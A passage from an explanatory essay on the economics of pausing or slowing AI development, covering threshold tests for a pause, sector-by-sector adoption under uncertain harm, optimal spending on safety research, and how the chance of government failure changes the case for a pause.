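Even so, the test favours AI by assuming that it would prevent every death. If AI would eventually prevent only half of all deaths, the threshold is half as high. A slow start makes little difference, since a pause moves the whole schedule back by a year. The threshold also falls if AI cures diseases but doesn't stop ageing. Most people who die in a given year are old, and a cure might give them ten more years each, whereas the average person would lose 40 years to extinction. Measured in years of life, the pause would then need to cut the risk by only 0.7 × 10/40, or about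 0.18 percentage points. Counting the lost year of economic growth, which the test leaves out, would raise the threshold.

It also leaves out future people. If someone gives all future people together nine times as much weight as the present population, extinction becomes ten times as bad, while a year's delay does almost no harm to future people. The threshold therefore falls to about 0.07 points.

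Barnett thinks the total risk is only about 10%, but even then a pause would pass his test if it removed about a fifteenth of that risk. He and Kokotajlo therefore disagree mostly about whether a real pause would reduce the risk that much, rather than about how much harm a delay would do.

### Slower adoption and more spending on safety

Governments can choose policies between a full halt and no control. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study an economy in which each sector decides when to adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster reveals the harm, some sectors can't go back to the old technology. But as time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

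A sector should adopt the technology when the extra output it gains this year exceeds its expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the damage if it can't. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful and, if it is, a 10% chance of a disaster each year. A sector would gain $10 billion a year from adoption. If a disaster happened, it would have a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, and would then suffer $1.5 trillion in damage. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion, so it should wait. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful has fallen to about 8%. The expected loss is then about $6 billion, so the sector should adopt it.

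The safest sectors should therefore adopt the technology first, with the others following as confidence grows. Firms left to themselves adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If a government can't set such taxes, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen may still do some good.

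They also find that a more powerful technology can justify slower adoption. Its benefits grow so quickly that a short delay gives up little of them, while the damage from a disaster grows just as fast. But they assume that wider use of the technology does not change how fast people learn about its danger. This may be reasonable for disinformation or cyberattacks, which a few early users would reveal. It fits misaligned superintelligence less well, because the only conclusive test may be to launch it. The model also deals with the use of AI in sectors such as schools or banks, whereas a company could cause a catastrophe with a system it never released.

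Another choice is to keep developing AI but spend much more on making it safe. Jones observes that if a life is worth $10 million, people should be willing to pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than annual American GDP per person, about $85,000. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP because of a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of people.

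The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his baseline, the risk is 1% over the next decade, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety each year, counting only the lives of people now alive.

Since nobody knows these numbers, Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But it was zero in a third of all runs, either because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it. When he let the risk range up to 10% instead of 2%, the average rose to 20.7%.

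Spending on safety would delay the cures that Bostrom and Barnett hope for little or not at all. But it's hard to see how anyone could usefully spend 8% of GDP on safety research, more than $2 trillion a year in the United States alone. The lower figure of 1% is easier to defend, though it still requires evidence that the research works. Jones also asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for the research. Such a tax would slow AI a little, and the government would have to spend the money well.

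### A planner who can fail

All these models have a planner who knows the odds, cares about everyone and carries out the best plan. Tabarrok objects that real governments are nothing like this. The calculation can include his doubts as a chance of failure.

Suppose a one-year pause works with probability *q* and then lowers the risk of catastrophe by *B* percentage points. If it fails, perhaps because the work moves to less careful developers, it raises the risk by *H* points. Either way, it costs people now alive 0.7 points, by Barnett's test. The pause is worthwhile when:

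*q* × *B* − (1 − *q*) × *H* > 0.7

*q* > (0.7 + *H*) / (*B* + *H*)

The table shows how likely the pause must be to work.

| Risk reduction if it works | Failure adds no risk | Failure adds 2 points | Failure adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 7% | 23% | 38% |
| 5 points | 14% | 39% | 57% |
| 2 points | 35% | 68% | 81% |
| 1 point | 70% | 90% | 95% |

If a successful pause would reduce the risk by ten points, as Kokotajlo guesses, pausing is a good bet even if it will probably fail. If success would reduce the risk by only two points, the government must be fairly reliable for pausing to be a good bet, and if failure could add five points, the government must be very reliable. Two people who agree about the danger of AI and the value of life can therefore disagree about the pause.

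The harm from a failed pause also depends on how it fails. If companies simply ignore the pause, the benefits of AI arrive on time and people lose almost nothing. The worst failure would stop civilian AI, including medical research, while military work continued. If a one-year pause lasts five years, the loss rises from 0.7 to about 3.5 points, which is more than a two-point reduction in risk could justify.

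The case for a pause still depends on a competent government, even when future people are given more weight. The extra weight makes the harm from delay almost irrelevant, but it magnifies the harm from a failed pause as much as the benefit from a successful one. If success would lower the risk by five percentage points and failure would raise it by five, someone who cares only about the living needs a 57% chance of success to favor a pause, and someone who cares overwhelmingly about future generations still needs more than 50%.
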